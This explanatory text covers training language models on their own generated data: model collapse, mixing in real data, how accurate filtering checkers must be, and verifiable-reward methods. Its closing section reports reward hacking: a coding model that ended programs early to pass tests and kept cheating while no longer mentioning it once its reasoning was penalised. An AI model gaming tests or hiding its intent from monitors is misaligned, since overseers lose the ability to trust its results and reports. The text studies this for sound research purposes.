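Checking drafts takes staff time, so the bank may want to skip it and train its model on whatever the model writes. In the *SELF-INSTRUCT* experiment, GPT-3 did much better after training on its own answers, even though many of them were wrong. The improvement is hard to explain, because a model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and the random numbers that pick each word, and random numbers contain no information about customers. A student can't learn anything from the output that wasn't already in the generator or the prompt.

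### Where the gain comes from

In many of the successful cases, the training data drew on a source outside the model being trained. A small model that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the stronger model's training. LLaMA wrote instructions to go with web pages that people had written. GPT-3 had neither advantage, and learned to respond to instructions mostly from its own answers.

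Training can also average out random mistakes in the labels, so that the student is right more often than the generator. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved a version of this for simple two-way classifiers. With unlimited unchecked examples, the student becomes perfect if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but learns to give the wrong label every time if more than half are.

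Real mistakes are rarely that random, and a student model learns the consistent ones. Feng and colleagues also trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. It got 20.2% of them right to within 1%. New networks trained on its unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million of those answers.

That leaves a checker, which adds a little information with each decision, because the decision depends on something other than the generator's weights.

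### Model collapse

Unchecked output does more damage when the training repeats. A bank might label this year's messages with last year's classifier, train a new classifier on them, and repeat this next year. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting decline model collapse. A model first loses rare cases, and eventually its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

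The simplest example of model collapse is a model that counts how often each kind of message occurs in its training set and then writes new messages at the same rates. If one message in a thousand reports a fraud, a training set of 2,000 should contain two fraud reports. There is about a 14% chance that the next set of 2,000 contains none (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14). If that happens, the next model gives fraud a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A category with 200 messages should therefore last about a hundred times as long as fraud.

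Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. The next model trained on that output, and so on for nine rounds. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the models even worse.

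In a second version, they put a random 10% of the original articles into each round's training set, and the models got only slightly worse. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) also reports that 10% real data in each round was enough to prevent collapse in a GPT model of that size.

### Keeping the real data and adding to them

The first version of the OPT experiment discarded the real data after one round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers don't do this. New text is added to old text on the internet, and Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

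They compared the alternatives in linear regression, where a model estimates a set of coefficients from noisy examples and then writes new examples for its successor. Each round adds fresh noise. If every round's data replace the last, the noise piles up, and after n rounds the error is

error = E × n

where E is the error of the first model, which trained on real data. If each round's data join everything before them, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise counts for 1/i as much, or 1/i² once the error is squared:

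error = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A third option is to discard the real data but generate a bigger set each time, twice as big in round two, three times in round three. The terms are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly without limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Rounds | Replace the data each time | Replace them with ever larger generated sets | Keep everything and add |
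|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk. Each round of training takes a step in a random direction, and larger training sets make the steps shorter. If the generated set doubles every round, the steps shrink fast enough that the total squared error is never more than twice the first model's.

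The last column of the table shows that keeping the real data limits collapse, since the error doesn't grow much. But the first model, trained on real data alone, is still the best in the table.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million weights, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. When each round's generated stories replaced the previous training data, the models steadily got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the generated stories were added to the earlier data instead, later models did as well as the first or slightly better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were generated too. For models that draw faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

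### Does mixing work?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that as little as 1% generated data can cause collapse. They also used linear regression, and for large training sets their result is approximately

error = σ² × d / n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of coefficients, n is the total number of examples, p is the share that is generated, and c² measures how far the generator's rule is from the true one. Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows, so past a certain point a larger training set with the same mixture stops helping, which is the paper's definition of collapse.

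The formula also explains something that came up repeatedly in the substitution experiments. Take σ² = 1, d = 10 and a generator, trained elsewhere, with c² = 0.02. A developer has some human examples and adds the same number of generated ones:

| Human examples | Error with human examples only | Error after doubling the set with generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0250 | 0.0175 |
| 4,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0063 |
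| 40,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0051 |

Adding generated examples helps when there are 400 human examples but hurts when there are 4,000. SuperGen's sentence pairs followed the same pattern. Giving the generated examples less weight doesn't keep them useful in the long run, because the best weight falls towards zero as the human set grows.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a generator that is wrong by a fixed amount, while in the other analysis the generator's error comes only from the limited data it trained on. They also mean different things by collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth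 round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while another, looking at the same graph, called it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

The definitions of model collapse can even give conflicting results within one experiment. Xu and colleagues analysed chains of models in which each model estimates the spread of a bell curve from the previous model's samples. The average error grows without limit because a few chains end up with an enormous spread, but in almost every chain the spread shrinks until the output hardly varies.

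Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that collapse threatens large models. In the counting model above, the number of rounds until only one kind of message remains is proportional to the size of the training set. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. But Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare cases seriously. The bank in the example would need thousands of rounds to lose all but one of its 77 kinds of query, but it could lose fraud reports in two or three.

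Developers who pre-train on generated text run a single round of this process. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on web text, model-rephrased web text, model-written textbooks, and mixtures of these. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse in many subjects. Rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, but mixtures with the textbooks levelled off much as the theory predicts. This may be because rephrased text keeps what a person wrote, while generated textbooks contain only what the generator had learned.

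The bank's plans also mostly involve a single round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output, and concludes that a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if its source is stable. This condition holds for a student that learns once from a strong, fixed generator, but not for a classifier that labels its successor's training data every year. For such a classifier, the bank should keep its original human labels in every year's training set and add a few hundred new ones.

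### How good a checker has to be

Real data stop the decline, and a checker can turn it into an improvement. Feng and colleagues worked out how accurate the checker must be. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The correct labels that survive make up (1 − p) × φ of the original set and the wrong ones p × ψ. The correct ones outnumber the wrong ones as long as p is below

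p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With no checker, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 0.5, which is the result about averaging out random mistakes. Suppose a weak generator is wrong 60% of the time, and a weak checker keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. Then p* is 0.75, so the generator's error rate is low enough. Of every 100 labels generated, the checker keeps 36 correct and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the kept labels are correct.

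In the eigenvalue experiment, a program with access to the right answers did the checking, and in some runs the researchers made it accept some wrong answers. With a perfect checker, the new network was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. It still beat the generator when the checker accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

The bank can estimate p* before it trains anything. Staff mark a couple of hundred generated messages as correctly or incorrectly labelled, and the bank counts how many of each kind the checker keeps. Because the formula assumes that mistakes are scattered, staff should also check whether the surviving mistakes have something in common.

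### When the checker is wrong

A checker that makes random errors lets some bad examples through, but one that favors a certain kind of example also skews the training data toward that kind, as a small worked case shows.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1.0, and a model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's answers are therefore 0.2 too low on average. A checker accepts every answer within 0.5 of the true value, from 0.5 to 1.5, which is 38% of them. The accepted answers average 0.98 because the checker has removed the long tail of low answers, though more of those that remain are near the bottom of the range than near the top. A new model trained on them, with the same spread as before, would be 0.02 too low on average instead of 0.2.

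Now suppose the checker is centred on 1.2, and so accepts answers from 0.7 to 1.7. The accepted answers average 1.17. If the new model writes answers for another round, and the same checker filters them, the mean moves closer still to 1.2. The table follows three checkers, assuming plenty of samples in each round:

| Centre of the checker's range | Mean at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
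|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the truth) | 0.8 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.076 | 1.098 | 1.100 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.168 | 1.197 | 1.200 |

With the checker centred on 1.1, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and then rises to 0.1. With the checker centred on 1.2, it falls from 0.2 to 0.17 and then returns to 0.2. After three rounds of filtering, the second model's error is as large as it was at the start, but in the opposite direction.

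Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved that this happens in linear regression generally. Filtering has two effects in the first round. It removes much of the random error that the first model picked up from its small real data set, and it pulls the model towards the checker's view. If the checker is nearly right, the first effect is larger and the model improves. Over many rounds only the second one matters:

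distance from the checker's centre after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × distance at the start + sampling noise

where ρ is a number below 1. A stricter checker makes ρ smaller, so the model arrives sooner, but at the same place. In the worked case, a checker that accepted anything within 2 of its centre would close only about a quarter of the gap in the first round.

Their experiments are consistent with the theory. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, had it generate more, and kept the 10% in each class that a second model rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the realism score (lower is better) was 21.2, close to the 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. But the checker had trained on those 60,000 digits, so the method still used all the human data. Checkers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and the weakest made the images worse.

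They also fine-tuned a small language model, with 135 million weights, to summarise news. In each round it summarised the training articles, and a program kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The scores rose for several of the 15 rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting value but did not collapse.

### Stricter checking isn't always better

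Even a checker that knows the truth can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that this can happen when training changes only some of a model's weights, as with the adapters described earlier.

The trouble is that a strict checker leaves few examples. In a simplified form of their result, the part of the error that comes from chance is

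chance error ≈ (s / (m × a)) × (δ² + L)

where s is the number of weights in training, m is the number of generated answers, a is the share that the checker accepts, and δ is how far an accepted answer may be from the truth. L is the error that stays in the frozen weights. If the model's answers vary a lot, halving δ roughly halves a. The table takes a as equal to δ and L as 0.01, and gives the error in units of s/m:

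| Accepted distance from the truth (δ) | All weights trained (L = 0) | Some weights frozen (L = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

When all the weights can change, a stricter filter helps because the accuracy of each accepted answer rises faster than the number of accepted answers falls. When some weights are frozen, their error limits how accurate each example can be, and lowering δ past a certain point would only discard examples. This may partly explain why Lee and Liang's strict filter sometimes left too little to train on, although their setting is far from linear regression.

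Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the model's answers helps. In the worked case, suppose the model's answers had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Nearly all of them would fall between 0.5 and 1.1. The checker would accept almost all of them, and the mean would stay at 0.8, because a checker can only choose among the answers it gets. A language model therefore needs a temperature high enough that its attempts at the same question differ, but not so high that most of them are useless.

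### When a model checks itself

Lee and Liang improved Qwen3-4B by having it reject its own bad solutions. By the argument at the start of this section, the model's judgments shouldn't add anything, because they come from the same weights as the solutions.

A model's own probabilities don't always identify its correct answers. In the eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues had the network produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. For 60.4% of the problems, at least one candidate was right to within 1%. When they chose the candidate the network rated most probable, only 19.2% of the answers were right, slightly fewer than when the network gave a single answer.

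Feng and colleagues got a different result on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Training on the summaries to which this model gave the highest probability produced a better model. They attribute the improvement to selecting among articles rather than among answers. Most of the articles were human-written text that was new to the model, and picking the most probable summaries probably picked the articles that were easy to learn from. Llama 3 was better at summarising, but it was no better than chance at choosing which of Llama 2's summaries to keep.

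Lee and Liang's model also had tens of thousands of questions that it hadn't trained on. Its checks probably gave a separate benefit, because reconstructing a question from a solution is a different task from solving it. A slip in the solution won't always recur in the reconstruction, so agreement between the two is some evidence that both are right. The checks can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misinterpreting what a fee covers.

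### Answers that a program can check

The checker is most reliable when a program can compare an answer with a known one or run code to see if it works. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic recipe in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning and an answer to each of 9,741 multiple-choice common-sense questions. A program kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Where the model failed, it got another try with the correct answer as a hint. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on everything the program had kept and repeated the process.

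GPT-J scored 36.6% with a few worked examples in its prompt and 72.5% after this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, without reasoning, reached 60.0%. Both methods used the same human answer key, so the extra 12.5 points came from reasoning the model had written itself.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled this up with Google's PaLM 2 in *Beyond Human Data*, calling the method ReST-EM. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. Models trained on their own correct solutions did better on new problems than models trained on human-written solutions. Additional rounds helped less and less, and eventually made the model worse on the programming problems.

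The later paper *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. The model attempted the problem repeatedly, and a program rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on about 1,200 problems. Its test accuracy kept rising long after it could reliably solve the training problem.

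One problem can't contain much mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability that the model already had. The researchers first trained on all 1,200 or so problems, then chose one on which the model's accuracy had fluctuated a lot, though many others worked too.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the same 500 test problems rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the checker. Random rewards often brought no gain in other model families. A large gain from checked training therefore isn't by itself evidence that the model learned anything from the checker, and a comparison with random rewards is an easy way to test this.

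Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used no human-written problems in *Absolute Zero*. One model both set and solved puzzles about short Python programs, such as working out what a program will output, or which input would produce a given output. Running the program checked the answer. As the problem-setter, the model received more reward the more often it failed as the solver, but none if it failed every time, which pushed it towards problems that were hard but solvable. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Average scores on mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-weight model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code.

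The 2026 work on self-made problems continues in this direction. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the program Lean checks proofs, so nobody has to supply an answer key, and Lee and Liang dispensed with both the key and the program. The human contribution has shrunk without disappearing:

| Method | What people still supplied for the task | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | 9,741 questions with answers; a few worked examples | Comparison with the answer key |
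| ReST-EM (2023) | 7,500 mathematics problems with answers; 2,342 programming problems with tests | Comparison with the answers; running the tests |
| One training example (2025) | One problem with its answer, chosen from about 1,200 | Comparison with the answer |
| Absolute Zero (2025) | One trivial program | Running the code |
| Self-Verified Distillation (2026) | Questions without answers | The model itself |

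All of them also started from a model pre-trained on a lot of human mathematics and code, or at least on ordinary human text.

### When a model can game the checker

A program that checks only the final answer accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right one time in five. If it tries the question 32 times, about six attempts will pass, and the next model will train on their worthless reasoning.

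Training can also expose unknown weaknesses in the checker. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was learning to write code that passes tests. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run and still get full marks, and this soon became common in its attempts. The researchers could spot the cheating because the model often wrote out its plan first, so they tried penalising plans that mentioned it. With enough of this penalty, the model stopped mentioning cheating but continued to cheat.

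This is the same problem as with the checker centred on 1.2. Repeated training moves a model toward whatever the checker accepts, and an exploitable test accepts some outputs its designers didn't mean to allow. More rounds and more samples then make the problem worse, because they give the model more chances to find those outputs.

No program can fully check most of the answers the bank wants, but a program could check part of an answer, for instance by comparing every amount in a generated reply with the current list of fees and rejecting replies that don't match. Training on the accepted replies would soon produce a model that never quotes a fee, because a reply without any amounts always passes. The bank could also require an amount in replies to questions about fees, but the model might then quote a listed fee for the wrong account. The staff who write such rules should read a new random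 sample of the accepted replies after every round of training.
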